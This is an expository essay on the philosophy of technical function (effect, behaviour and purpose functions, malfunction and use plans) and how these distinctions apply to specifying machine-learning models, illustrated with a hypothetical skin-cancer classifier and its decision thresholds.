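# Effect Functions and Purpose Functions of Technical Artefacts, and Their Use in Specifying Machine-Learning Models

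## What it means for an artefact to have a function

In the philosophy of technology, the *effect function* of an artefact is the effect that people want its behaviour to have. Its *purpose function* is the state of affairs that they want this effect to help bring about. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) gives the example of an electric screwdriver, whose effect function is to tighten or loosen screws and whose purpose function might be to hang a painting.

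The distinction between effect functions and purpose functions explains how a device can do exactly what its makers built it to do and still fail to do what somebody wanted it for. For example, a screwdriver may drive a screw cleanly into plaster that is too soft to hold a framed painting. The painting falls, even though nothing is wrong with the screwdriver.

Pieter Vermaas and Dingmar van Eck drew the distinction in their work on how engineers describe what they design. The philosophers Ratti and Zuchowski applied it to machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples. They speak of a *misalignment* when an effect function does not further the purpose function, meaning that the artefact's effect does not help with what people want the effect for. This is narrower than the word's meaning in AI safety, where it usually concerns whether a system pursues people's goals.

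### The dual nature of artefacts

An artefact is an object that someone made, and a technical artefact is one that its maker intended to serve a purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* uses the purpose condition to exclude by-products and waste, such as sawdust, which carpenters produce but do not saw wood to get. Whether works of art count is disputed, and most philosophers who write about technical artefacts leave them aside.

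Peter Kroes, a philosopher at Delft, holds that technical artefacts have a dual nature. In *Technological Explanations* (1998), he gives the example of a television set, which is a physical object that behaves according to the laws of nature and also a thing for producing moving pictures. It is a thing for producing pictures only within a context of human action, where somebody can use it as a means to an end. A structural description of an artefact gives its physical properties without mentioning a goal. A functional description, such as "something to tighten and loosen screws", doesn't specify what the artefact consists of or how it works.

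A description of an artefact's structure cannot be deduced from a description of its function, or vice versa. Many different structures can perform the same function, so a list of requirements does not determine a single design. One structure can also perform several functions, which is why an archaeologist who digs up a worked stone has to infer its use as the best explanation of its shape, and may be wrong.

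Engineers nevertheless get from one description to the other every day. Kroes's example is the Newcomen steam engine, which drained mines from about 1712. Fire turns water into steam. A valve lets the steam into a cylinder, and the piston rises. The valve closes, a jet of cold water condenses the steam, and a partial vacuum forms. The atmosphere presses the piston down, and a large beam passes the force on to the pump rods, which lift water. This explanation draws on known physical phenomena and the design of the engine, but it must also include a series of actions, the opening and closing of valves, because the engine's physical structure alone doesn't explain how it pumps water.

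Kroes also mentions that the engineer John Smeaton built steam engines for blowing furnaces. These engines pumped water up to a reservoir, from which it ran down to a waterwheel that drove the blowing machinery. So the engine had the same effect at the furnace as at the mine, raising water, but it served a different purpose, which nobody could have discovered by inspecting the piston.

Vermaas (2009), in *The Flexible Meaning of Function in Engineering*, argues that a full description of a device contains five concepts: structure, behaviour, function, action and goal. In the Newcomen engine, the structure would be the cylinder and beam, the behaviour the motion of the piston, the function the raising of water, the action the tending of the engine, and the goal a dry mine. Engineers usually give a shorter description, either a physical one that links structure, behaviour and function, or an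 intentional one that links goals, actions and function. Function appears in both, which helps to explain why people can use the word fluently while some are thinking of the machinery and others of the goals.

Kroes and Meijers (2002), in *The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts*, built a research programme on the idea that artefacts are designed physical structures which realise functions, and that functions refer to human intentions. They acknowledged that it is hard to say where a function resides. If it exists only in the minds of designers and users, it is unclear how it relates to a particular physical object. If it belongs to the object, a physical description should include it, but physical descriptions do not. Vaccari (2011) later objected that the programme had improved our understanding of design and use but had not produced a persuasive metaphysics, because it dealt mainly with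 how people ascribe functions to artefacts and justify their beliefs about them. This objection may well be right, but it does little to weaken the distinction between effect and purpose, which is a tool for ascribing and checking functions and does not require a position on what an artefact ultimately is.

### A function sets a standard

To say that a thing has a function is to say what it ought to do. Kroes and Meijers take this as a sign that functions lie outside the physical picture of the world, because an artefact can perform its function well or badly, whereas a stone cannot roll down a hill badly. Baker (2009) makes the same point in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*. The laws of physics apply equally to a working machine and a broken one, and the broken one falls short only in relation to its intended function.

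Not every shortfall is a malfunction, and Baker offers a definition that sorts the cases. An artefact malfunctions if and only if it fails to perform its intended function, where

- it is physically possible to perform that function, and
- the failure occurs when a competent operator tries to use the artefact for that function, under the conditions for which its designers made it.

If a driver presses the brake pedal and the car does not slow down, the brakes have malfunctioned. A car that will not run because its tank is empty has not malfunctioned, since nobody designed it to run without fuel. A computer that a two-year-old cannot use has not malfunctioned either, since it was not designed for two-year-olds.

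Baker describes an amulet that is supposed to protect its wearer and harm her enemies when she utters certain incantations. Its mechanism operates as planned, but the intended result does not follow. This differs from a device that fails because its mechanism does something the designer did not expect, such as one that explodes because gas builds up more pressure than she allowed for. Baker does not call the amulet's failure a malfunction, because no amulet could have done better.

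As with the amulet, everything went as planned up to a point before the painting fell, but Baker's reason for excusing the amulet does not apply here, because hanging a painting is possible. Her definition allows the screwdriver only one intended function. If that function is to turn screws, nothing has failed, even though the painting is on the floor. If it is to hang paintings, the screwdriver has malfunctioned, though nothing is wrong with it. Giving the screwdriver both an effect function and a purpose function avoids these problems. A *malfunction* is then a failure to deliver the effect, and *misalignment* is when the effect does not further the purpose. An artefact can meet the standard for one function while failing to meet the standard for the other.

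### A trained model as an artefact

A machine-learning model is less obviously a technical artefact. Kroes and Meijers remark that technical artefacts always seem to be "kickable", and they put computer programs among the objects that resemble screwdrivers in some ways and social creations, such as codes of law, in others.

More recent authors have treated AI systems as technical artefacts anyway. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, describes an AI system's structural side as its training examples, learning procedure and resulting model. He accepts that many of these components are virtual, whereas Kroes had stressed the material. On the functional side, he separates tasks, which yield the system's "bare outputs", from goals outside the system, such as approving a mortgage application. He warns in a footnote that adapting the distinction between effect and purpose to AI would take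 more work than it seems. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, also treats AI systems as artefacts and sorts them by "techno-function", the technical capability their designers intend. Predicting credit risk scores is one example, which describes an effect but not what a bank wants the scores for.

An invented example can introduce the vocabulary needed for that work. Suppose a hospital wants help deciding which moles to remove. It has 10,000 photographs of moles, each with a pathologist's finding on the tissue. The doctors want to know whether a mole is malignant, and this is the *target*. The recorded finding, 1 for malignant and 0 for benign, is the *label*. The label stands for the target and usually matches it, but the two differ when a pathologist misreads a slide. The photographs and their labels are the *training data*.

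The *model* is a mathematical rule with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training adjusts these until the outputs come close to the labels. Given a new photograph, the trained model returns a number between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that the mole is malignant. Engineers call this output a *prediction*, even though it concerns the mole's present condition. If the output is a category, "malignant" or "benign", they call it a *classification*.

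### Three uses of the word "function"

People who work on such a model use the word "function" in three senses, often in the same conversation. One, the sense discussed so far, is what the thing is for.

The mathematical sense is different. Write *x* for a photograph, θ for the parameters and *p* for the output, so that

*p* = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*).

Here *f* is a function in the sense of a mapping, which assigns one output to each input. Kroes (2012), in *Technical artefacts*, notes that a technical function has a normative element that a mathematical function lacks, in that an artefact ought to transform the input into the desired output. Suppose that *f* returns 0.1 for a photograph of a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. This is the value of *f* for that input, and it counts as an error only once somebody has said what the model should do. Kroes adds that a mathematical function may represent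 the input and output of an artefact even when the artefact is not performing its intended function.

A *loss function* is also a mapping, but one with a particular job in training. Ratti and Zuchowski describe it as the distance between the correct prediction and the prediction that the system generates. For labels of 0 and 1, engineers often use the logarithmic loss,

*L*(*y*, *p*) = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)],

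where *y* is the label. For a malignant mole *y* is 1 and the second term vanishes. An output of 0.9 then costs −ln 0.9, about 0.11, and an output of 0.1 costs −ln 0.1, about 2.30. Training searches for the values of θ that make the average loss over the training data as small as possible.

The loss ranks models by how close their outputs are to the labels in the files, and engineers choose it partly because a computer can minimise it efficiently. The formula does not include whether a surgeon removes a patient's melanoma in time, so the loss is not a measure of how well the model serves its purpose. To avoid confusion, we can keep "function" for what a thing is for, call *f* a mapping, and call the loss function simply the *loss*.

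The gap between loss and use appears when the hospital has to act on the model's output. A surgeon either removes a mole or leaves it, so somebody must set a *decision threshold*, the output above which the hospital treats a mole as malignant. Ratti and Zuchowski cite SPIRIT-AI, a reporting guideline for trials of medical AI, under which developers should state this threshold explicitly. Their example is a skin-cancer system whose users remove a lesion at a probability of, say, 80 per cent.

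Any threshold allows two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a benign mole that the system classifies as malignant, and a *false negative* is a malignant mole that it classifies as benign. Suppose that 50 of the next 1,000 moles are malignant and the model behaves as follows.

| Threshold | Malignant moles found | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 47 | 3 | 100 |

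Both rows have the same mapping and the same loss. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 finds seven more cancers but leads to 80 more needless operations. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how bad each error is for the patients and on what the hospital wants the classifications for. Ratti and Zuchowski conclude that a new user who minds false positives more than false negatives needs to know how the developers settled the trade-off before deciding whether to use the system.

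*Deployment*, the stage at which people use the trained model on cases outside its training data, brings in new users. The new cases may differ from those in the training data. Ratti and Zuchowski repeat an example from earlier literature of a system that has learned to recognise COVID-19 from symptoms such as cough, fever and loss of smell. When the virus mutates and these symptoms become less common among the infected, the system's performance drops even though nobody has changed it. On Baker's definition this might not even count as a malfunction, because the system, like the car with the empty tank, is now outside the conditions for which its designers made it. The conditions a model needs are much harder to see than a car's need for fuel, and users can recognise that those conditions no longer hold only if somebody has identified them and written them down.

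## Three things engineers call a function: behaviour, effect and purpose

Three engineers might describe a car's function differently. The first might write that the car converts petrol and air into motion, heat and exhaust gas. The second might write that it accelerates when the driver presses the pedal, and the third that its passengers reach the coast. Only the first description shows that the car needs petrol.

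Vermaas sorted engineers' uses of the word "function" into three main meanings, which van Eck (2015) restates in *Mechanistic explanation in engineering science*. Ratti and Zuchowski cite van Eck for their terms. Two of the meanings are the effect function and the purpose function. The third is the *behaviour function*, the behaviour that people want from a technical artefact.

Van Eck calls these meanings "archetypical", meaning the most common ones, and does not claim that the list is complete. Some engineers use "function" for what a user deliberately does with a device. Others, who reverse-engineer finished products to learn how they work, use the word for what a product actually does or what they expect it to do, whether or not anybody wants it to.

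### The screwdriver under each description

Behaviour functions belong to design methods in which engineers treat a device as a converter of flows, meaning the materials, energy and signals that enter or leave it. Van Eck takes the example of an electric screwdriver from the design researchers Stone and Wood. In their method, "loosen/tighten screws" stands for a conversion in which screws and electricity go in, and screws, torque, heat and noise come out.

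The inputs and outputs have to match under the conservation laws of physics. Screws therefore appear on both sides, because the tool neither makes nor destroys them. The energy has to balance as well:

*E*<sub>electricity</sub> = *E*<sub>turning</sub> + *E*<sub>heat</sub> + *E*<sub>noise</sub>.

Suppose the screwdriver draws 100 joules while driving one screw, and 60 of these go into the turning. Energy is conserved, so the description must also include the other 40 joules as heat and noise, although producing these is not the screwdriver's purpose.

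An effect function describes only the part of an artefact's behaviour that matters technologically, so its inputs and outputs do not have to balance. The screwdriver's effect function is "loosen/tighten screws", which leaves out what produces the turning and any other outputs. The same description would also fit a screwdriver turned by hand.

Van Eck gives the screwdriver's purpose function as "having connected materials". In his doctoral thesis, *Functional Decomposition* (2011), he had written "to connect materials", which could be mistaken for something the screwdriver does. The later phrase is awkward, but it describes a condition of two pieces of wood. Designers intend this condition, and the screwdriver's behaviour and effects are supposed to help bring it about when somebody uses the tool.

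| Kind of function | Electric screwdriver | What the description leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Screws and electricity in; screws, torque, heat and noise out | What anybody wants the screws for |
| Effect | Loosen or tighten screws | The electricity, the heat and the noise |
| Purpose | Having connected materials | The screwdriver |

The wording of a function does not always show which kind it is. In the thesis, van Eck gives "combine sheets" as the effect function of a stapler, although connecting materials, which is very similar, is a purpose in the screwdriver example. This is presumably because a stapler joins the sheets itself, by driving a staple through them and bending its legs, while a screwdriver only turns the screw. Whether two boards end up connected also depends on the length of the screw, the grip of its thread and the state of the wood.

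The thesis also lists "to wash laundry" as a purpose of a washing machine, but this reads much more like an effect. Naming the condition the owner wants, clean laundry, would be clearer. *Technische Functies*, a set of Dutch lecture slides on design methods, does this for a hair dryer, giving its purpose function as "dry hair" rather than blowing hot air.

### Which function can be derived from which

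According to van Eck, effects are subsets of behaviours. If we list everything that goes into and comes out of an electric screwdriver and cross out the electricity, heat and noise, the effect remains. But we cannot work out the behaviour from the effect alone. Van Eck gives the example of petrol and electric cars, which convert energy differently but both deliver acceleration. If we know only that a car accelerates, we cannot tell whether it uses petrol or electricity.

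This asymmetry needs a qualification, because whoever crosses items off the list has to know which of them people want. Vermaas (2013), in *The coexistence of engineering meanings of function*, reports an example from the engineers Kitamura and Mizoguchi. A heat exchanger can serve as a heater or as a radiator. Its function is to give heat in the first case and to remove it in the second, but its behaviour does not depend on why it was installed. A complete list of its flows would include both the heat one side loses and the heat the other gains, but would not show which is the function.

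So van Eck is right that effects follow from behaviour, but to identify an effect *function* we also need to know which effect people want. Engineers usually supply this information without noticing. When they list the flows of the screwdriver under the heading "loosen/tighten screws", they have already picked out the desired effect.

An artefact's purpose does not follow from its behaviour or its effect. A tight screw does not guarantee that two boards are connected, since the screw may be too short to reach the second one. The purpose of having connected materials does not imply the use of a screwdriver either, because glue and nails also connect materials. Van Eck's explanation is that behaviour and effect functions refer to features of the artefact, while purpose functions refer to states of affairs outside it. An engineer therefore cannot tell by examining a screwdriver that the plaster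 behind a painting is too soft.

Van Eck seems to mean that an effect function describes what the artefact does, including what it does to the things it acts on, while a purpose function describes the situation once the artefact and everything else involved have acted. "Outside" does not mean outside the casing, because the tightening of a screw also takes place partly outside the screwdriver.

Van Eck studies how engineers explain how machines work, and for this he uses only behaviour functions and effect functions. He treats both as kinds of *role function*, an idea from the philosopher Robert Cummins. An item has a role function if its capacity to do something helps to explain a capacity of the system that contains it. The heart functions as a pump in the circulatory system because its pumping helps to explain how that system transports food, oxygen and waste. Similarly, the motor of an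 electric screwdriver has the function of turning the gears. We could describe this function either with all its flows or by the wanted effect alone.

The better description depends on what the engineer is trying to explain. In reverse engineering, engineers remove components one at a time and watch how the whole product's behaviour changes. They want the full flows because they are trying to learn how the product works and may later redesign it.

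When an engineer is trying to find out why the screwdriver's bit does not turn, however, a complete account of every flow through every part would make the fault harder to find. Van Eck describes a diagnostic method in which engineers begin with effect functions, leaving out structure and behaviour, and check which component is failing to deliver its effect, for example whether the motor turns and whether the gears pass the rotation on. Once they have found the component, they use detailed models of its behaviour to see what is physically wrong with it. Van Eck calls this combination "local specificity and global abstraction", because it gives much detail about the faulty part and little about the rest. He also points out that the coarse description already explains why the tool is malfunctioning rather than working normally, even before anybody has opened the gearbox.

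### From a goal to a structure in five layers

The three meanings are easy to tell apart, but engineers still use one word for all of them. Vermaas thinks this is because of how engineers reason when they design something. The five concepts he finds in a full description of a device, illustrated earlier with the Newcomen engine, also form a sequence. He reconstructs it from a scheme by Brown and Blessing and from his own work with Wybo Houkes. For a screwdriver, the sequence is as follows.

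1. The designer begins with a *goal*, a state of affairs that future users are to achieve with the device. Here it is two boards that hold together.
2. Next come the *actions*, the deliberate manipulations by which users can reach the goal. They set the bit in the head of the screw, press the tool against it and pull the trigger. Vermaas and Houkes call such a series of actions a use plan.
3. The designer then decides which *functions* the device needs if these actions are to succeed. A function in this scheme is a physicochemical capacity, such as the capacity to turn a screw.
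4. After that the designer works out a *behaviour* that would give the device this capacity. Behaviour covers how the device changes over time and how it interacts with its surroundings. The motor draws current, turns the bit and grows warm.
5. Finally the designer fixes a *structure*, the physical and chemical make-up of the device, that will behave in this way. For the screwdriver this means a battery, a motor, gears and a chuck to hold the bit.

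In practice, designers also move back up the layers. For example, a designer who finds at the fourth step that the motor gets hot enough to burn the user's hand may go back to change the functions or the actions. Vermaas argues that even these returns pass through the layers in order.

The functions in this scheme lie between what people do and what the device physically does. They are closer to van Eck's effect functions than to his behaviour functions, because a capacity, like an effect, need not satisfy conservation laws. In Vermaas's example, a battery's function is naturally described as creating electrical energy, even though energy cannot be created. A description of its behaviour would have to say that it transforms chemical energy into electrical energy.

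### Three design methods that skip layers

Many design methods leave out some of the five layers, and Vermaas argues that these omissions affect the meaning of "function" in each method. He compares three methods.

| Design method | Route from goal to structure | Meaning of "function" |
|---|---|---|
| The full scheme | Goal → actions → function → behaviour → structure | Capacity |
| Lind's multilevel flow modelling | Goal → function → behaviour → structure | Capacity, or desired effect |
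| Stone and Wood's functional basis | Goal → function → structure | Intended behaviour |
| Gero's function-behaviour-structure model | Goal, treated as the function → behaviour → structure | Purpose |

In 1994 Lind presented multilevel flow modelling, a method for modelling complex plants that omits the actions of users. Lind defines functions as the roles that a designer intends a system to have in achieving the goals of the larger system it belongs to. A function in this method contributes to the goal directly, rather than by helping the user's actions succeed, as it does in the full scheme. Vermaas regards this as a small change. For instance, an engineer using either definition would describe the function of a pump in a plant as something like "moves water".

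The functional basis, which Stone and Wood published in 2000, leaves out more. A designer starts from customer needs and turns them into one overall function for the product, written as a verb and a noun, such as "tighten screws". At this stage the product is a black box with flows of material, energy and signals going in and out. The designer then breaks the overall function down into a network of basic functions, chosen from a standard library of operations and flows. For an electric screwdriver, these might include storing electricity, converting it into torque and transmitting the torque to the screw. Finally, the designer finds existing solutions for each basic function and combines them.

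In this method, the designer goes from goals to functions and then from functions to structure, with no separate stage for actions or behaviour. But a designer cannot choose a motor without considering how much energy goes in and what comes out. In the functional basis, this information is in the functions, which the designer writes as conversions that obey the conservation laws. Vermaas concludes that "function" here means intended behaviour, and that the method still uses the concept of behaviour under another name.

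Gero's function-behaviour-structure model, from 1990, keeps a separate layer for behaviour. The client supplies the functions, and the designer must turn them into a description from which somebody could make the device. *Technische Functies* outlines the steps: the designer consults a database that links functions to behaviours, then one that links behaviours to structures, and then analyses the result. The model has separate symbols for the behaviour the designer expects and the behaviour of the chosen structure, so an analyst can compare them.

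Gero defines functions as "design intentions or purposes". If these are users' purposes, then a function is the same as a goal, and the word means a purpose function. Vermaas acknowledges that Gero can also be read as using the word for effects. A later paper by Gero and Kannengiesser lists "providing view" and "controlling noise" as functions of a window. The first concerns what the people in the room want, while the second is closer to an effect of the glass. On the second reading, Gero's method leaves out both goals and actions and begins with effects. Gero's writings support both readings, so the meaning of "function" can shift within a single method as well as between methods.

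Vermaas has also changed his description of what Lind means by "function". In 2010 he drew his three archetypes from these authors, taking intended behaviour from Stone and Wood, purpose from Gero and "desired effects of behaviour" from Lind. In 2013, when he analysed which layers Lind's method omits, he described Lind's meaning as a capacity. Vermaas (2011), in *Accepting Ambiguity of Engineering Functional Descriptions*, uses both descriptions within a few pages.

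An effect and a capacity are not quite the same. A screwdriver in a drawer has the capacity to tighten screws but isn't tightening any. We would still say that tightening screws is its function, so "capacity" is the more accurate word for an artefact that nobody is using. For most other questions the difference hardly matters, since neither description has to respect conservation laws and neither includes the user's goal. An effect function can therefore be understood as the effect that people want from an artefact when they use it, and the artefact keeps this function when nobody is using it.

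Vermaas considers four responses to this variety of meanings, from making everybody adopt one meaning to accepting that the meanings have no common core. He reasons that leaving them as they are, at least in design, lets engineers choose among several ways of simplifying a difficult task. An engineer assembling a product from known components doesn't need a description of what users do, and one talking to a client may not want to begin with flows of energy.

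The variety also hampers the exchange of information between colleagues and between computer systems, and van Eck reports in his thesis that engineers themselves recognise this. Vermaas mentions the databases of past designs that accompany some methods. Stone and Wood have such a database, and so does Gero. Filling either one with functions in the other's sense would be counterproductive, because an engineer searching for something that converts electricity into torque would not find it under "connected materials".

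### Earlier pairs

Before Vermaas distinguished three meanings, several engineers had distinguished two, though not always the same two. Chakrabarti (1998) found two views of function in the literature on mechanical design. On one view a function is intended behaviour, at the same level of abstraction as behaviour itself, and on the other it is a purpose, at a higher level. He argued that on both views a function differs from behaviour because somebody intends it, whereas behaviour is what a thing actually does or is expected to do. His two views correspond to the behaviour function and the purpose function. He had no separate category for the effect function, such as "tighten screws" considered apart from the electricity.

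Chandrasekaran and Josephson worked in an artificial intelligence laboratory at Ohio State University and wanted computers to help engineers reason about designs. They needed a precise definition of "function" because a computer cannot rely on an engineer's intuitive sense of the word. *Function in Device Representation* (Chandrasekaran and Josephson, 2000) distinguishes a *device-centric* meaning, in which a function is a desired behaviour of the device, from an *environment-centric* meaning, in which it is a desired effect of the device on its surroundings.

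Their paper describes some simple electrical parts that can illustrate the difference. A battery has voltage *B* and internal resistance *r*, and a resistor has resistance *R*. A switch joins them in a circuit. From the equations that Chandrasekaran and Josephson give for each part, it follows that the current when the switch is closed is

*I* = *B* / (*R* + *r*).

The current heats the resistor, so that its surface reaches a temperature *T*<sub>S</sub> that depends on *I*. They also describe a resistor in a volume of air. The temperature of the air, *T*<sub>V</sub>, rises from its original value *T*<sub>A</sub> but stays below that of the surface, so that

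*T*<sub>A</sub> < *T*<sub>V</sub> < *T*<sub>S</sub>.

Together these parts make a small electric heater. In device-centric terms, its function is to pass the current *I* through the resistor and bring the surface to *T*<sub>S</sub> when somebody closes the switch. In environment-centric terms, its function is to warm the air. The environment-centric description contains no voltages or resistances, but it depends on somebody having put the resistor in the air they want to warm, which the circuit diagram does not show. If somebody buries the resistor in sand, the circuit can carry the same current while the room stays cold.

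Chandrasekaran and Josephson call the way people place and connect a device its *mode of deployment*. They say engineers often leave it implicit, but argue that engineers must state it to reason correctly and completely about a device. This may be the most useful idea in their paper for anyone interested in purposes, because deployment is one of the things that can go wrong while the device itself works perfectly.

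The device-centric meaning corresponds well to the behaviour function. The environment-centric meaning is harder to place, but it is probably closest to an effect function. Warm air is outside the heater, as a purpose would be, but the heater still produces it, and the people in the room may want it for their comfort or to dry their washing. Chandrasekaran and Josephson discuss needs in the world separately from the functions of the artefacts made to satisfy them, and these needs are nearer to what van Eck means by a purpose. Chandrasekaran and Josephson also allow mixtures of the two meanings, which refer partly to the device and partly to its surroundings. On their account, a designer starts from an environment-centric function and works towards a device-centric one.

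The closest predecessor of the distinction between effect and purpose is in Deng (2002), *Function and behavior representation in conceptual mechanical design*, which divides functions into *purpose functions* and *action functions* and relates them to different levels of the design hierarchy. Deng was studying the early stage of mechanical design, when engineers have a function in mind but no definite device, and he thought confusion over "function" and "behaviour" was holding up research on this stage. As Vermaas describes the method, engineers can map purpose functions onto action functions. For example, they can start with a washing machine's purpose function, "to wash laundry", and arrive at action functions that describe what the machine is to do.

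"Action" has a different meaning here than in Vermaas's five layers, where actions are what the user does. Van Eck cites Deng both for purpose functions and for functions as desired effects, which suggests that an action function is something the device does and corresponds to an effect function. Deng has no behaviour function, but Van Eck notes that methods built on effects or purposes typically include a separate description of behaviour, and the conservation laws apply to that description. An engineer who uses such a method for an electric screwdriver still has to account for the electricity, heat and noise, but as part of its behaviour rather than its function.

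## Who sets the purpose, and where the effect ends

Van Eck and Weber (2014), in *Function Ascription and Explanation*, define a purpose function as the purpose for which somebody designed an artefact, so the designer's wishes determine it. But a painter who uses a screwdriver to open a tin of paint has her own purpose, which the tool may or may not serve.

It is also unclear how far along a chain of results an artefact's purpose lies. Somebody turns a screw with a screwdriver to fix a hook, fixes the hook to hang a painting, and hangs the painting to furnish a room. Any of these results could be the screwdriver's purpose.

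### Use plans and the ICE theory

*Produced to Use* (Houkes and Vermaas, 2009) begins with use plans, the series of actions by which people use artefacts to reach their goals. To make coffee, for example, a person puts water in a percolator, fills the filter with ground coffee, and so on until there is a fresh cup. This is a use plan for both the percolator and the ground coffee.

*Developing plans of use* describes designing as mainly working out a use plan and telling other people about it. If the plan needs an object that does not exist yet, the designer also has to describe that object. The paper contrasts this with the usual view, in which designers start from required functions and turn them into a description of a physical thing.

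As a result, many people who have never built anything count as designers. In *Technical Functions*, Houkes and Vermaas (2010) give the example of the telephone, which Alexander Graham Bell developed to help people who were hard of hearing. Bell, the engineers who later adapted it for general communication, and parents who use a telephone to listen in on their sleeping children all count as designers.

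Houkes and Vermaas call their account of functions the ICE theory, because it combines elements of intentional, causal-role and evolutionist theories. It gives the conditions under which a person is justified in ascribing a function to something. A person justifiably ascribes a capacity to an object as its function, relative to a use plan and to a body of evidence, if

- I: she believes that the object has the capacity, and that the plan leads to its goals partly because of this capacity;
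- C: she can justify both beliefs from the evidence; and
- E: she has told other people about the plan and these beliefs, or she has received the plan from others, with testimony that its designer holds these beliefs.

The evidence may be experience, testimony, or scientific and technological knowledge. Suppose a man buys a percolator with a leaflet that explains how to make coffee. He believes that the percolator can heat water and that the plan works partly because of this, and he has made coffee with it every day for a week. He can therefore justifiably say that heating water is one of its functions. If the heating element burns out overnight, his belief the next morning is false but still justified. The percolator still has the function but fails to perform it, which is what we want to say about a malfunction.

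In the ICE theory, a function is a capacity, as it is in Vermaas's five layers, and the purpose is the goal of the use plan. Van Eck and Weber apply this to the computer mouse, whose function is to indicate positions on a screen. The goal of its use plan may have been to let people give a computer commands without touching the keyboard.

The ICE theory treats misalignment differently than Ratti and Zuchowski do, because its first condition requires a belief that the plan works. Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, repeats the philosopher Beth Preston's example of bug zappers, which are supposed to reduce the number of mosquitoes by killing them. Some evidence indicates that they are not very good at this and might even increase the number nearby. An owner who learns of this evidence can still believe that her zapper kills insects, but she may no longer be able to justify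 believing that hanging it on the terrace will reduce the number of mosquitoes there. If she can't justify that belief, she can no longer say that killing insects is the zapper's function relative to that plan.

In Ratti and Zuchowski's terms, by contrast, the zapper keeps its effect function but is misaligned with its purpose. The ICE theory can accommodate this only by adding another use plan with a more immediate goal, such as killing insects. It can, however, naturally place the fault in the owner's plan. The handbook chapter *Use plans* lists effectiveness among the standards for judging a plan, and the owner's plan is ineffective even though the zapper works.

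### Selection history and causal roles

Preston gives designers a smaller role in determining an artefact's functions. As van Eck and Weber describe her account, a capacity an inventor intends for a new artefact is at first only a *system function*, a role the artefact plays in some larger arrangement. The artefact acquires a *proper function* when people keep reproducing it because it performs well, and users, not inventors, determine whether it does.

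Van Eck took the idea of a role function from Robert Cummins. On Cummins's account, something has a function if it contributes to what the surrounding system can do, regardless of its history or anyone's intentions. Preston uses the same idea for her system functions.

The table applies the three accounts to a screwdriver used as its maker intended, a screwdriver used for something else, and a telephone whose inventor and user want it for different things.

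| Case | ICE theory | History of reproduction | Causal role |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carpenter turns screws with a screwdriver | A function, relative to a plan that the maker passed on | A proper function, because people go on making screwdrivers for this | A function in the system of carpenter, tool and boards |
| A painter opens a tin with a screwdriver | A function relative to another plan, but not proper use | Only a system function | A function in the system of painter, tool and tin |
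| The inventor wants a telephone to help the hard of hearing, and a user wants to chat with her sister | Carrying speech is a function relative to both plans | The proper function depends on which successful use led people to go on making telephones | The function depends on which system somebody analyses |

The accounts agree about the carpenter but not about the painter. For Houkes and Vermaas, proper use means carrying out a plan that has become a social institution, usually because acknowledged designers devised it and passed it on. They would say that a screwdriver is not a paint-tin opener, although people sometimes use it as one. The distinction can matter in practice, since many warranties cover only damage that occurs in proper use. *Knowledge of artefact functions* connects the idea of "improper" use with a division of labour in which designers tell users how they ought to use an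 artefact.

If the painter worked out the trick by herself and has told nobody, the ICE theory oddly implies that she cannot yet justifiably ascribe the function of opening tins, because she does not meet the condition on communication. Her purpose is just as real before she tells anyone, so this condition seems unnecessary for purposes, whatever its merits for functions.

On Cummins's account there is no difference between the carpenter and the painter. The account also admits effects that nobody would call functions. A car's noise contributes to a busy street's capacity to keep its residents awake, but keeping them awake is not what the car is for. And a broken screwdriver contributes nothing to fastening boards, so on this account it has no function that it could fail to perform. Artiga makes this objection, as do Houkes and Vermaas. It is serious for anybody who wants to distinguish malfunction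 from misalignment, because it means that the account does not allow for malfunctions.

The inventor and the user of the telephone agree that its effect should be to carry speech, and disagree only about what the speech is for. The ICE theory allows both to be right, each relative to a plan. On Preston's account, the first telephone had no proper function, whatever its inventor wanted, and telephones acquired one later because users had success with them. So users as a group can give the telephone a proper function that its inventor did not intend, but one user with an unusual purpose cannot.

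Preston's account may better explain why there are still telephones, and it also covers functions that nobody intended. For example, Artiga notes that totem poles reinforce a group's identity even if nobody in the group consciously wants them to. But a purpose function is by definition a state of affairs that people want, so reinforcing the group's identity would not be a purpose function of totem poles until somebody wanted it. Artiga combines the two approaches. In his paradigm case of a function, people have reproduced a type of artefact partly because of some effect, and somebody in control also designs, makes or intends to use the particular artefact for that effect. A screwdriver meets both conditions for turning screws, but presumably not for opening tins. This is a good way to find an artefact's central effect function, but it would not help the inventor and the user settle what telephones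 are for.

The ICE theory seems the best of these accounts for describing purposes, because its use plans include goals and can differ from person to person. Its drawback is that an artefact can have as many purposes as it has use plans. Counting only proper uses reduces the number, but sometimes more than one purpose remains. Aspirin has established use plans both for an occasional high dose against pain and for a low daily dose to prevent blood clots. Houkes and Vermaas also consider the river Rhine, which is properly used for industrial cooling in some places and for swimming in others, under different regulations. The Rhine has no maker who could settle its purpose, but for some manufactured products the law names the party that must declare the purpose.

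### Chains of ends

After we have settled on one screwdriver and one person who wants to furnish a room, we still have to decide where the screwdriver's effect stops and its purpose starts.

Jon Bell (2004), in *Representation of function*, needed to decide where the effect ends because he was designing a language that software could use to interpret simulations of engineered systems. He suggests that structure is what is inside a device, behaviour is what happens inside it, function is what happens at its surface, and purpose is the goal it enables outside. For example, a torch's function is to light its lamp when the switch is on, and its purpose is to help somebody see.

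The torch can go wrong in two ways. If the switch is on and the lamp stays dark, the function has failed and the user cannot see. If the lamp is lit while the switch is off, the battery runs down. Jon Bell points out that the drained battery cannot be expressed in terms of the torch's purpose, which is to give light. An engineer who described the torch only by its purpose could therefore miss this fault, which is a good reason to describe the effect as well.

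But the "surface" in this scheme is the boundary of whatever system the engineer chooses to simulate. Van Eck and Weber describe a related method for analysing faults, in which pressing a car's brake pedal is the trigger, lit red lamps are the effect, and warning the driver behind is the purpose. This fits an analysis of one car's wiring. In a simulation of a whole line of traffic, the lamps would be the same, but both drivers would be inside the system's boundary, so the warning would happen inside it too.

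In Gero's example of a window, Vermaas places "providing view" nearer to a purpose and "controlling noise" nearer to an effect, but either phrase can describe a purpose or an effect.

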